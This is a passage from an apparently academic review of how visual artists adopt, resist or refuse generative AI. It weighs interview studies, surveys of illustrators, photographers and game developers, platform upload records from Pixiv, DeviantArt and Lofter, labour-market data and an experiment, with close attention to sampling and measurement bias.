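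Refusal was also common among the 15 queer artists in the United States whom Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. Eight never used generative AI, six used it rarely and one used it sometimes. They worked in many forms, from illustration and fan art to crochet and musical theatre. The artists' attitudes did not always match their use. One who felt neutral about AI never used it, and another strongly disliked it but used it occasionally.

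These artists saw art partly as a way to form a community and remember its past, and they thought AI excluded other people. The researchers illustrate this with Keith Haring's *Unfinished Painting*, which Haring deliberately left incomplete to represent the lives that AIDS cut short. In late 2023 someone used AI to fill in the blank space that carried this meaning and posted the result, which outraged many people.

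Taylor and colleagues describe refusal as something artists do together and have to keep working at. In their account, it is a position in its own right, as it was for Rogers's organic farmer. They draw on a theory that values refusal as a way of imagining a better future, so they may have been especially alert to it, as the researchers in Shanghai were to adoption.

Only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art, so most had no employer to push them towards AI and few clients to lose by using it. That alone can't explain why they refused AI, because the Chinese hobbyists were in the same position and still came to rate it at around 6 out of 10.

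### Interviewing only people who use AI

For *Generative AI in the Applied Arts*, Andreou, Pereira and colleagues (2025) interviewed only artists who already used AI. The ten participants were designers, filmmakers and other professionals, and eight of them lived in Europe. The interviews took place before the paper was submitted in February 2025. The participants liked how quickly they could sketch ideas and try out variations. They mostly described resistance as something other people felt, especially artists who had spent years acquiring traditional skills.

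This is to be expected, given how the researchers chose their interviewees. Traditional illustrators who hated AI did not qualify, so they appear only in descriptions by colleagues who had already started using it. Those colleagues may attribute an illustrator's refusal to fear or habit when the illustrator would call it a matter of principle.

The users had objections too. A designer in the United Kingdom praised AI for speeding up repetitive tasks but said of AI-generated content, "It's stealing, and there is no law around it". The designer's use of AI is pragmatic adoption, but the interviews can't show whether the designer had once refused to use it, because they lasted only 20 to 30 minutes and focused mainly on how AI had changed the participants' work.

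Bautista, Fabon and Cervantes (2025), in *AI-Generated Art*, interviewed five professionals in the Philippines who combine traditional and digital methods. Using AI was again a condition of taking part. Most valued it for saving time on tasks such as backgrounds and colour matching. One, a graphic designer and consultant, was strongly critical and sounded like a resister despite using AI, saying that people who rely only on it are not true artists. Another worried that people would mistake all of their work for AI output.

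For the master's thesis *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Artistic Practice*, Isosävi (2025) interviewed five contemporary artists in Finland. All five used AI, mostly to work faster and find ideas, and they often used its errors creatively. They worried about copyright, bias and artists' incomes, and thought AI's progress was inevitable. Two of the Indonesian students had said much the same about inevitability, but they were resigned to AI, while the Finnish artists were actively using it.

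### One interview and a remembered past

When people describe how their opinion has changed, they often infer what they used to think from what they think now and from a general idea of how such opinions usually change. An artist who knows that "everyone hated AI in 2022" may sincerely remember hating it, even if they barely noticed it at the time.

The interviewer's questions can encourage this. Zhang and Li asked students how their views had changed, and Sanchez and colleagues wrote some of their questions to prompt comparisons between early and current work. These are sensible questions, but they encourage people to tell a story with a before and an after, and a student whose opinion had changed in no clear direction might still tell one.

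The yearly interviews with the digital painters are less prone to this problem. In *Where Does the Human End?*, for example, by 2025 a painter was describing as exploitation what they had called efficiency in 2023. A single interview in 2025 might have recorded only the complaint about exploitation.

A single interview can also make a temporary opinion look permanent. The seven Indonesian artists who rejected AI may have been in a first stage in 2024 that they would later leave, or their refusal may have been a settled choice. Only interviewing them again could show which.

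Dated evidence would help show how artists felt about AI at the time. Sanchez and colleagues checked that each artist's earliest work with machine learning came from before 2020, so they did not have to rely on memory for when the artists had started, but they had no such check on how the artists felt. An interviewer could ask illustrators to bring old social media posts, saved images or messages to clients. If an illustrator says they were always open to AI but posted a "no AI" badge in December 2022, the badge is better evidence of how they felt then.

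### Type of artist or country?

The clearest differences between types of artist appear within China. Gallery artists there described no period of resistance, while digital painters and most of the art students did, although all three groups lived under the same government and could read the same news in 2023 and 2024. The studies' different questions and recruitment methods may explain some of this, but the type of work probably matters more. AI generators threatened the painters' income much more directly than installation artists' income.

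The students differed in a similar way. Zhang and Li list where AI might be useful in each subject. Students of information art and design could see a use for it at every step, and those in visual communication wanted it for ideas and graphic design. Zhang and Li list no uses for it in sculpture, easel painting, or dyeing and weaving. Artists' views of AI may depend more on their discipline than on their country.

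Artists who use AI as a medium also express similar views in different countries. Wang Xin in Shanghai liked being able to train Stable Diffusion, and some of the artists in Sanchez and colleagues' international group missed being able to train and alter their models. These artists cared more about control over the model than about how polished the pictures were.

But the type of artist doesn't fully explain the differences in attitude. The Indonesian illustrators and the Chinese digital painters did similar jobs, were roughly similar in age and had access to similar tools in 2024, yet most of the Indonesians rejected AI, while the Chinese painters rated it highly. The countries may differ in what clients want or in how artists' communities talk about AI. Recruitment also differed, because the Chinese painters had volunteered for five years of interviews about AI. The groups are too small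 to tell how much of the gap is due to the country.

Artists in China, Indonesia, Europe and the United States objected to training AI on other people's work without permission. Artists in China and the Philippines worried about what others would think if they used AI, or seemed to. Whether the objection to training stopped artists from using AI often depended on what they sold and to whom.

The table lists the groups in the order they appear above. It gives the publication date for groups with no known interview date.

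| Group | Country | Date | Number | Chosen because they used AI? | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery artists | China | 2023–2024 | 30, plus 23 arts professionals and a survey of 110 | No | Towards acceptance, with no resistance described |
| First-year art students | China | May–June 2024 | 20 | No | From dislike to amazement to frustration, then to skill for some |
| Artists using machine learning before 2020 | Several | September 2024–April 2025 | 30 | Yes | From early enthusiasm to new tools, old tools or withdrawal |
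| Digital artists | Indonesia | 2024 | 9 | No | Seven reject AI and two accept it; earlier views unknown |
| Queer artists | United States | Published 2026 | 15 | No | Mostly refusal; eight never use AI |
| Applied artists | Mostly in Europe | By February 2025 | 10 | Yes | Towards use, with ethical objections |
| Artists mixing traditional and digital methods | Philippines | Published 2025 | 5 | Yes | Towards use, with one strong critic |
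| Contemporary artists | Finland | Published May 2025 | 5 | All used it | Towards use, with worries about copyright and income |

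## Surveys of working artists

Interviews with a few dozen artists can't show how common refusal is. Surveys of hundreds or thousands should, but those from 2025 and 2026 gave very different results. About 15% of the 378 professional artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues use generative AI in their work at all. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,033 creatives use AI every day, according to a survey by Envato, a company that sells stock images, templates and AI tools. Both figures may be accurate for the people who answered, because the surveys reached different people and counted different things as use.

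### The 378 artists

Jiang and colleagues surveyed visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They accepted anyone who identified as a professional visual artist or had earned any money from making visual art, including illustrators, designers, videographers and tattoo artists. Three quarters of respondents made their living mainly from art.

The researchers recruited 35 of the artists through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted, and did not check these 35 further. The other 343 came through social media and had to send evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link to the questions. Nobody was paid, which also gave impostors less reason to take part.

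The 85% of respondents who never use generative AI in their work avoid both chatbots and image generators, and 88% never use image generators. Almost all respondents (99%) dislike generative AI, and 92% dislike it strongly. But 45% come across generated images in their practice every day, and only 6% never do.

About 57 of the 378 artists use generative AI. Only about four of all those surveyed did not express dislike of it, so at least nine in ten users must dislike it. This is a clear case of pragmatic adoption. Unlike the Chinese painters, these artists had not come to like AI by the time they were using it.

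Three quarters of the respondents said generative AI had made their job less secure or their clientele less stable, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Fewer (54%) said it had reduced their income, and 43% were neutral. Artists may notice fewer enquiries before their income falls, or they may be more pessimistic about opportunities because these are harder to count than income. The survey records artists' own judgements of AI's effects, which are weaker evidence than job records.

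A few respondents were doing better. An illustrator who also makes traditional prints said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers because people cared about handmade things. About 17% felt positive about the future of their career, and 61% felt negative.

### Artists who tried AI and then refused it

Some respondents had experimented with image generators in the early 2020s and then stopped. One illustrator and designer tried to make still pictures and short animations, but the tools "consistently failed to produce useable results". Others stopped after learning more about the ethics, including an illustrator who gave up Midjourney because of the pictures it was trained on.

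These artists went through the painters' first two phases in reverse, starting with curiosity and practical use and ending with refusal. Their refusal can't be due to unfamiliarity with the tools, the explanation people who favour AI often give.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how many artists tried image generators and then stopped, and their question about use can't be used to identify them. An artist who used Midjourney for a month in 2022 and one who has never opened an image generator would both answer "never" today. Asking whether artists had ever used a generator for paid work, and when they last did, would separate the two.

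Artists who stopped using generative AI because the pictures were poor could return as the pictures improve, but better pictures don't give those who stopped over consent a reason to return. The survey closed before OpenAI or Google released any of their 2026 tools.

### Pressure from both sides

About a third of the respondents said their superiors or clients encouraged AI use, about a third said they discouraged it, and 32% said neither. Some chose "neither" because their employers wanted different things.

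Clients who discouraged AI worried about copyright, quality and their reputation, or about confidential material ending up in someone else's system. The strongest warning came from the scientific illustrator, who said that art directors blacklist artists who use AI and that "being caught with AI art is a death sentence" in any serious field. No art director confirms this one artist's account, but a rumour of blacklisting can deter illustrators almost as much as actual blacklisting. Colleagues can disapprove too. A tattoo artist described a shop that was "pretty vocally opposed" to AI, though not everyone there agreed.

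Bosses mostly pushed workers to use AI. One media and marketing worker recalled being told that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", even though every department that tried it had reported mixed results. An animator said AI was "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory". An art director thought only the chief executive and the staff immediately below them liked it. Another artist and their managers avoided the subject to keep the peace.

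Artists who had used generative AI often did so because of pressure from an employer or client. But about 34% of respondents had been encouraged to use AI and only 15% use it, so more than half of those encouraged never use it, even if every user was among them. P10, the Chinese painter who said there was "no choice", may have been under more pressure than these artists, or less opposed to AI in the first place.

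Artists would find it easier to escape the prisoner's dilemma that Shi and colleagues describe if they could agree not to compete on speed, but few of these artists have an organisation through which to do so. Although 38% work in an industry with organised labour, only 12% are members, and 57% feel that AI has weakened their own power to negotiate.

### Who answered, and who would admit to using AI

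Jiang and colleagues wrote their survey in English and recruited largely through the social networks of the first author, a professional illustrator. Of the 372 people who gave a location, 218 lived in the United States, 38 in Canada and 80 in Europe. Only three lived in East Asia, so the survey can't show whether artists in China or Japan refuse AI as often. Two thirds of the respondents identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. The researchers also warn that they presented the survey as a study of AI's impact on the workplace, which probably attracted artists with strong and negative views.

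Among the respondents, 85% refused AI and 15% used it. If refusers were more likely than users to answer the survey, the share of refusers among all professional artists would be lower. It would be 70% if refusers were 2.4 times as likely to answer, and 50% if they were 5.7 times as likely.

A ratio of 2.4 is easy to believe when the invitation spreads from one illustrator's friends to their followers on Bluesky, while a ratio of 5.7 is harder to believe but possible. The survey is therefore good evidence that refusal is common among North American artists in circles like these, but poor evidence that the share in the whole profession is close to 85%.

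Checking portfolios may also have skewed the results. Artists who send their portfolio to a fellow illustrator are no longer anonymous, so those who secretly use AI and fear a blacklist have a reason to answer "never" or not to answer at all. Hidden use is apparently common elsewhere. According to May, over half of the creatives in Envato's survey don't tell clients that they use AI.

Researchers who study embarrassing behaviour sometimes use a list experiment, in which no individual has to admit to the behaviour. Half of the artists would see four harmless statements, such as "I work at night", and report only how many are true. The other half would see the same four plus "I have used an image generator in a paid job". If the first group averaged 2.1 and the second 2.4, that would imply about 30% of the artists had used one in a paid job. The method needs a large sample. With 378 artists,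 the estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

Japanese surveys partly make up for the lack of respondents in East Asia, but the available figures cover income rather than use. In spring 2026, the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association surveyed about 300 creators, including illustrators, and 22% said generative AI had reduced their income in the past year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes another survey, in which the figure was about 12%. Those who lost income often had clients who demanded AI tools, lower fees and shorter deadlines. Both shares are far below the 54% in Jiang and colleagues' survey. Some of the gap may exist because the Japanese questions covered only one year, and Japanese artists may also have lost less income.

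### British illustrators, 2025 and 2026

In surveys by the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, the share of illustrators who had lost work because a client chose generative AI rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026, when 549 illustrators answered. The Beijing News (新京报) article *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) reports that more than half of the illustrators had earned less from illustration in the past 12 months, and 22% had lost over half of that income. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, nearly a quarter put the year's loss at £10,000 or more. The association warns against blaming AI for everything, since a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets have also hurt illustrators.

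AI can also enter the work of illustrators who never use it. Clients had given 62% of the survey's respondents briefs or mood boards containing AI-generated pictures, and had asked 36% to copy, correct or redraw such a picture. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comics artists were among both those who lost work and those whom clients hired to refine AI art.

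The share answering yes rose from 32% to 46%, but anyone who has ever lost a job to AI will presumably keep answering yes. In a fixed group of illustrators, the share could therefore only stay level or rise, even if clients had begun to return. If the same people had answered both times, about one in five of those who had not lost a job to AI by 2025 would have lost their first within the following year.

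But the 2025 and 2026 respondents were probably not the same people. The association's report also draws on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, about nine times as many as answered in 2026. The mix of respondents can change the result a good deal. In 2026, 60% of the illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, against 36% of the others. The average was 46%, so roughly 42% of the respondents must have belonged to the first group. If that share was smaller in 2025, some of the rise comes from the change in respondents. It can't explain the whole rise, because at the 2026 rates even a survey without any marginalised illustrators would have found 36%, which is higher than the 32% found in 2025.

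The invitation to the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, opens with a list of harms, such as reduced fees and imitation of illustrators' styles. The association says it will use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government, and asks readers to share the link with illustrators, agents, educators and graduates. It also invited illustrators whom AI had not affected, but those who have lost work to AI have more reason to respond.

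About 600 of the 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers answered a similar survey in 2026, and 58% of them, about 350 people, said they had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). If none of the members who didn't answer had lost work, the share among all members would be 12%, and if all of them had, it would be 92%. The true share is surely well inside those limits, but the survey alone can't show where.

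Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) adds that the share was also 58% in 2025, while the average reported loss more than doubled. Different members probably answered each year, because an unchanged share among the same photographers would mean that none of them had lost work to AI for the first time during the year.

### Game developers, 2024 to 2026

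The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a yearly industry event, surveys people who work in games, including the concept artists and animators whose jobs most resemble those of the Chinese painters. In 2024, 18% of respondents thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry. GDC (2026) reports that the share rose to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, while the share who saw a positive effect fell from 13% to 7% from 2025 to 2026. Visual and technical artists were the most critical, with 64% calling the effect negative.

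Artists' colleagues were almost as hostile. The figure was 63% among game designers and writers and 59% among programmers. Programmers have not had their pictures scraped, and many find AI helpful for code, so some of the artists' hostility may come from things they share with everyone at a games company, such as layoffs and managers who are keen on AI. One in ten developers had lost a job in the year before the 2025 survey (GDC, 2025).

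Game developers' opinion of generative AI worsened while their use of it hardly changed. PlayStation Universe's *GDC Survey Finds 52% Of Developers Work At Companies That Are Using* (2025) reports that 36% used it themselves in 2025, and TechSpot (2026) reports the same share for 2026. One respondent would rather leave the industry than use it. Others use it against their will, as reflected in the Wccftech headline *AI Is Theft, I Have to Use It Otherwise I'll Get Fired*.

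The share of GDC respondents who use generative AI stayed level at 36%, but use inside game studios may have fallen. GDC widened its 2026 survey to represent more of the industry, according to the foreword to its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). 80 Level's *GDC Survey* reports that 30% of respondents at game studios use generative AI, against 58% at publishers, support teams and marketing firms. For those two shares to average 36%, about a fifth of the respondents must have worked outside the studios. If the 2025 survey included far fewer such people, use inside the studios fell. The same article reports that 47% of upper management use AI, compared with 29% of employees at lower levels, so the people who encourage AI also use it most.

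The survey is only a rough guide to artists' views. In an earlier report, *State of the Game Industry 2023*, only 19% of respondents worked in visual arts, even though people could select several roles. The question is also about the industry, and a concept artist can find AI useful for mood boards while thinking it is ruining the business. Even so, a large group that includes many artists grew more hostile to AI between 2024 and 2026, when the Chinese painters' scores had already risen and levelled off.

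### Counting "creatives" and counting "use"

AI looks much more welcome in surveys of creatives in general. Adobe, which sells Photoshop and the Firefly image generator, surveyed 1,433 people in the United States and Britain for *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026). It placed 41% of them in a "pragmatic middle" that is open to AI but not convinced by it. Most of this group use AI at least weekly, 25% use it daily, and 86% say it has been good for their work overall.

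| Source | People counted | What they do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Professional visual artists | Ever use image generators in their work | 12% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Professional visual artists | Ever use generative AI of any kind in their work | 15% |
| TechSpot | People who work in games | Use generative AI tools as part of the job | 36% |
| Adobe | Graphic designers | Use AI daily | 41% |
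| May | Creatives | Use AI daily | 58% |

Much of the difference comes from who counts as a creative. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) combines "creative pros and creators", so its total can include people who make videos for social media as well as people who paint book covers. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 creatives, 200 are illustrators and 800 are marketers, video editors and web designers. If 15% of the illustrators and 70% of the others use AI, the overall share is 59%, even though most of the illustrators do not use it.

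What counts as "use" matters as much. In the 2026 games survey, 81% of those who use generative AI use it for research or brainstorming, 47% for daily tasks such as emails, and 19% to generate assets (the pictures, models and sounds that go into a game). So if 36% of respondents use generative AI, about 7% of respondents use it to generate assets. That is lower than the 12% of Jiang and colleagues' artists who ever use image generators, although AI use had seemed more than twice as common in the games survey.

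Some uses of AI don't show in the finished picture. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* describes creative professionals who compare their own ideas with AI output and start over if AI produces the same idea, so that their work doesn't look like AI's.

Questions about attitudes can mislead in a similar way. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 78% of British creative professionals surveyed by the University of Exeter agreed that AI work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences". That statement combines two claims, so an illustrator who thinks AI pictures all look alike but sell well could not answer accurately. Queen Mary University of London found that 73% of creative workers thought generative AI was changing the quality of work, but they could have meant for better or worse.

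Artists can also see AI as both a threat and a positive development. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) found that 62% of artists agreed that AI models threaten art workers, and 45% agreed that AI art models are a positive development. Those shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of the artists agreed with both. A survey that asked only one of the two questions would have made the same artists look more fearful or more enthusiastic than they were.

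Sponsors on both sides have an interest in the results. Envato and Adobe benefit if AI looks normal, while the illustrators' and photographers' associations, which are asking the government for protection, benefit if it looks harmful. These interests don't make the figures false, and Envato published the unflattering finding that only one in four creatives had gained financially from AI. But sponsors decide whom to survey, and a company that surveys its customers reaches people who have already chosen to buy from it.

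A large sample doesn't correct for an unrepresentative one. Contra Labs' *Creative Intelligence Report* (2026) reports answers from more than 150,000 creatives. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, but that figure covers only chance differences in who gets sampled. The calculated margin would be just as small if all 150,000 had come from a mailing list for AI enthusiasts.

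Adobe found that working creatives use AI in some parts of their work and keep it out of others. This still has some value for the question of phases, because Adobe might have preferred a simpler result. The finding resembles P6's rule about faces in a much larger group, although Adobe doesn't show that these people resisted AI first.

Adobe found the least excitement about AI among people aged 18 to 24, most of whom started work after image generators arrived. This is surprising if resistance was only a reaction to the shock of 2022, because the youngest should then be the most relaxed about AI. But in Adobe's separate study of 3,300 people training for creative work in eleven countries, newcomers used AI more broadly than working creatives did. The youngest seem to use AI freely but without much enthusiasm, which also doesn't fit well with a move from resistance to adoption.

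### Different people each year

The surveys by GDC and the two British associations are repeated cross-sections, which put similar questions to a new group each time. They can show that opinion in an industry has shifted, but not how any individual's opinion changed.

In the games survey, the share who thought AI was harmful rose from 30% to 52% in a year, but these totals do not show how many people changed their minds. If the same 100 people had answered both times, it could be as few as 22, if nobody stopped thinking AI was harmful, or as many as 82, if all 30 critics stopped thinking so and 52 of the other 70 started. If entirely different people answered, perhaps nobody changed their mind. Only a study that follows the same people, as Meng and colleagues did with the painters, can distinguish these cases.

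Surveys of working artists can also understate opposition to AI because they leave out people who have quit the field. One critic, a costume designer, told Jiang and colleagues about plans to leave for a PhD in a subject unrelated to art.

Jiang and colleagues could fix this by surveying the same artists again, since they sent most of them personal links. They would need to keep artists who had left the profession in the sample and ask each former user why they stopped. If the artists who gave up because of poor results were using image generators by 2027, while those who objected to the training data still refused, the 85% would include two very different groups.

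## Platform records, job data and experiments

Interviews and surveys rely on what artists remember and are willing to admit. Art-sharing websites date every upload, and many uploads have a tag marking the picture as made with AI, so researchers can see what people posted before and after image generators arrived. But many people on these sites are hobbyists, and what people post may differ from what they make. Wage data and experiments cover some of what the uploads leave out.

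### More pictures, and more alike

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied over 4 million pictures by about 53,000 artists on one of the largest art-sharing sites. About 5,800 of the artists had adopted an image generator. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. For example, if adopters went from 10 uploads a month to 16 while everyone else went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of AI would be four extra uploads a month, because adopters would probably have made the other two anyway.

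Adopters posted about 7 extra pictures in the month they started using AI and about 15 extra in the next month. The increase then shrank to a lasting gain of about 25%. Viewers also became more likely to mark the pictures as favourites, doing so on about 2% of views before adoption and about 3% by the sixth month.

Adopters' subjects also became less varied on average, although their most unusual subjects became slightly more unusual. In visual style, both the average picture and the most unusual one became less distinctive. These software measurements are consistent with the Chinese painters' complaint in 2025 that AI pictures all looked the same.

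AI can increase the number of pictures an artist posts without a matching increase in work, since one prompt can produce four versions to upload. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) studied 31,076 creators. They described each picture's subject in words, mapped the descriptions so that similar subjects lay close together, and counted the pictures at the outer edge, which were the least like the others. AI users made about 2.2% more of these than similar artists who did not use AI, but only because they posted more pictures. If they had posted the same number, they would have made about 2.1% fewer.

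These results support the pragmatic part of the three-phase account, because someone who gets more done and pleases more viewers has a practical reason to continue. They are weaker evidence about professionals because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the site they studied caters to hobbyists. The studies also don't test whether adopters had resisted AI first, and some of the 5,800 may have used it from the start.

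### A flood of newcomers

On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at the style of anime and manga. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv, a Japanese site for art in that style, were made with AI, according to *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of Pixiv's illustrators had adopted AI.

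Of the 674,668 illustrators who had posted before the launch, only 0.49%, or about 3,300, went on to post mostly AI pictures. Another 23,145 new illustrators arrived who posted mostly AI pictures, and newcomers made about 90% of all the AI content. The site changed quickly while nearly all of its established members carried on drawing. A group can therefore seem to be adopting AI even when very few of its established members have done so.

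This analysis ends in March 2023, when Meng and colleagues' painters were only beginning to warm to AI, so it doesn't rule out later adoption. It also misses less visible uses, such as generating backgrounds for an illustration or sketching from a generated reference, and Kim and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound.

Adoption rates depend heavily on how adoption is defined. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) studied artists whose work DeviantArt had featured on its daily page, and counted as an adopter anyone who had tagged at least one picture as AI art. By that standard, about 11% had adopted AI by the end of 2023. An artist who tried Midjourney for one evening and posted the result with that tag would count as an adopter for Lin but not for Kim and colleagues.

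### Artists who held back their work

To study how other artists reacted, researchers looked for moments when AI suddenly affected some artists more than others. In November 2022 DeviantArt launched its own generator, DreamUp, and by default made every picture on the site available for training. Lin compared digital artists who did not use AI with makers of jewellery, dolls and woodwork, whom image generators threaten less. Kim and colleagues compared Pixiv's illustrators with its comic artists, who were less affected because NovelAI could not reliably keep a character looking the same between panels.

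Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, studied two Chinese sites, Lofter, which launched an image generator, and Graffiti Kingdom, which banned AI art. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study of photographers on the stock photo site Unsplash, after some of the site's images had gone into a dataset for AI research.

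| Source | Event | Who changed | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | DeviantArt launches DreamUp | Digital artists, compared with craft makers | 21% fewer uploads |
| Kim and colleagues | NovelAI launches its generator | Pixiv illustrators, compared with comic artists | 10% fewer uploads |
| Huang and colleagues | Lofter launches a generator | Creators on Lofter | Less activity |
| Huang and colleagues | Graffiti Kingdom bans AI art | Creators on Graffiti Kingdom | More activity |
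| Esade | Pictures from Unsplash go into an AI dataset | Photographers in the dataset, compared with similar users | About 40% fewer uploads |

Artists seem to have withheld work from DeviantArt rather than produced less. Lin could also count Instagram uploads for 1,467 of the artists. Their uploads to DeviantArt fell by 24% compared with the craft makers', but there was no significant change on Instagram. The Instagram estimate is fairly imprecise, though, and is consistent with anything from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%. Still, the timing fits an objection about consent. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had been available for months, but most of these artists protested only when they learned that their own pictures were in the training data by default. DeviantArt reversed the default after two days, but many of them stayed angry.

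After the launch, new bookmarks on Pixiv illustrations also fell by about 30% relative to those on comics. Bookmarks matter financially because illustrators on Pixiv earn money by turning admirers into subscribers and customers. Uploads fell by about 14% among illustrators who linked mostly to places where they sold their work, and by about 9% among the others. Bookmarks fell more in franchises with many AI pictures. Uploads showed the same pattern, but it was weaker and could have been due to chance.

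Some of the illustrators most exposed to AI changed what they drew. They used fewer of the tags that were popular with AI users and spread their work over more franchises, so that someone who had drawn only Pokémon might add Naruto. In the coping model this is disturbance handling, the response of people who feel threatened but have some control. The three-phase account does not include this response. These illustrators were adapting to AI without using it, so researchers who surveyed them only about use would count them as refusers.

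The size of the fall depends on which artists are sampled. On Pixiv, illustrators in the most productive 1% cut their uploads by about 15%, while those in the less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that some of this second group may have used AI for sketches or details. Lin's larger estimate comes from artists good enough for DeviantArt's front page. So the people who withdrew most were probably more like professionals than the average user, which is consistent with professionals having more to lose.

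### Did they leave?

The evidence is weakest on whether artists who rejected AI left altogether. Lin found no significant difference between digital artists and craft makers in how many stopped posting, but began collecting data ten months after the launch and so missed artists who had already closed their accounts. Kim and colleagues followed each illustrator only from first upload to last, so someone who stopped uploading in November 2022 disappears from the data in December instead of being counted as having zero uploads. If illustrators left more often than comic artists did, the true fall in uploads was larger than 10%.

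Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, examined 15.2 million works on Pixiv. The number of people active each month with accounts at least five years old stayed at about 23,000 after AI arrived. The number of new artists posting only human-made pictures was about 4% lower in early 2023 than a year earlier. Uploads of human-made pictures fell in May 2023, which Wei and Tyson attribute to artists leaving in protest at the misuse of AI. Pixiv tightened its rules that month, banning AI pictures that imitated a particular artist, and the number of new artists recovered.

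*At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) looked at a much smaller sample, 250 artists from ArtStation and DeviantArt with more than 2,000 followers each. It found that established artists posted less between 2021 and October 2023, while newer ones posted more. The study had no comparison group like Lin's craft makers, so the established artists may simply have become busier or lost interest in posting over the years.

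The clearest evidence of leaving comes from Unsplash, where photographers whose pictures were in the dataset were significantly more likely to leave than other photographers. Nobody asked them why they left. Illustrators may not have left at the same rate, because those who work on commission have to keep finding new work, whereas photographers can sell pictures they took years ago.

The two Chinese sites are closest to the painters' own situation. Lofter launched its generator in March 2023, when the painters' opinion of AI was starting to rise steeply. According to Lin, an earlier version of Huang and colleagues' study estimated that uploads fell by 40% to 50%, and the fall lasted even after Lofter removed the generator. So while 17 painters who had volunteered to talk about AI were becoming more favorable to it, many other Chinese artists were protesting. The same artist could do both,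 for example by using AI for a client's backgrounds while refusing to upload any more pictures to Lofter.

These records could test the first step of the three-phase account. Lin made a list of anti-AI tags, such as "noai" and "stopaiart", to avoid mistaking protests for AI pictures. A researcher could use the same list to find artists who protested in late 2022 and check how many later posted work tagged as AI. Resistance would look like a real stage if most later adopters had protested first, but if hardly any had, the protesters and the adopters were mostly different people. The records would miss artists who use AI secretly, but the dates would not depend on anyone's memory.

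### Pay and hours

Upload counts are a poor guide to artists' income. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2026) used American job data to examine whether artistic occupations more exposed to generative AI did worse after late 2022 than less exposed ones. The data came from employers' payrolls, household surveys that include freelancers, and a survey that followed the same workers over time and asked about their use of AI.

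In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis describes the estimated effects on earnings as close to zero and sometimes slightly positive. Some estimates pointed to weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations, but others did not. Hours changed more clearly than pay. One explanation Makridis offers is that work became more intense, with more versions and more coordination for the same average pay.

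That resembles the experience of the Chinese painter who was making many times more concept drawings for about the same money. It does not match what 54% of Jiang and colleagues' respondents reported, which was that AI had reduced their income, though both could be right for several reasons.

The most important limitation is that Makridis measured exposure to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The measure estimates how many of an occupation's tasks such a model could do or help with, so it suits writers and editors much better than illustrators. An illustrator who lost book cover commissions to Midjourney could be in an occupation that counts as barely exposed. Those losses would then lower pay in the comparison group and make any effect harder to detect.

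Average pay could also hide losses, because it rises when the lowest earners quit. The employment results are too unclear to rule this out. The data also cover only the early years, and lost clients may take time to show up in annual income.

On Pixiv, which is closer to the freelance trade, people who sold their work lost attention and posted less. This makes the pressure that illustrators describe easier to believe. But bookmarks don't measure commissions, and neither Makridis nor Kim and colleagues measured what clients pay for a picture or how often clients decide not to order one. Illustrators' own reports are still the more direct evidence of lost work, though the illustrators who choose to answer may not be representative.

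The household surveys also can't show whether the pressure led artists to adopt AI. That would require data on each artist's income and AI use over time, to see whether artists took up AI before or after their commissions fell. Makridis's panel data come closest to this, and they show artists using AI mostly for ideas, drafts, learning and routine tasks, which is also how the painters began using it.

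### Giving illustrators a generator

An experiment can show what artists do when AI is available but optional. For *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) had 219 professional and student artists each make two illustrations of scenes from well-known novels in August and September 2024, with up to 150 minutes per picture. All made the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 had access to Tiamat, a generator similar to Midjourney that works well in Chinese, and 51 randomly chosen artists again worked without AI. The artists earned 100 yuan plus prizes of up to 10,000 yuan for the best pictures. Experts scored the pictures without knowing which involved AI.

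Of those who could use the generator, 79% did. Access to it cut working time by an average of 24 minutes compared with the control group. If access didn't change how long the non-users worked, the saving was about half an hour per user. The average score rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which is small and could be due to chance.

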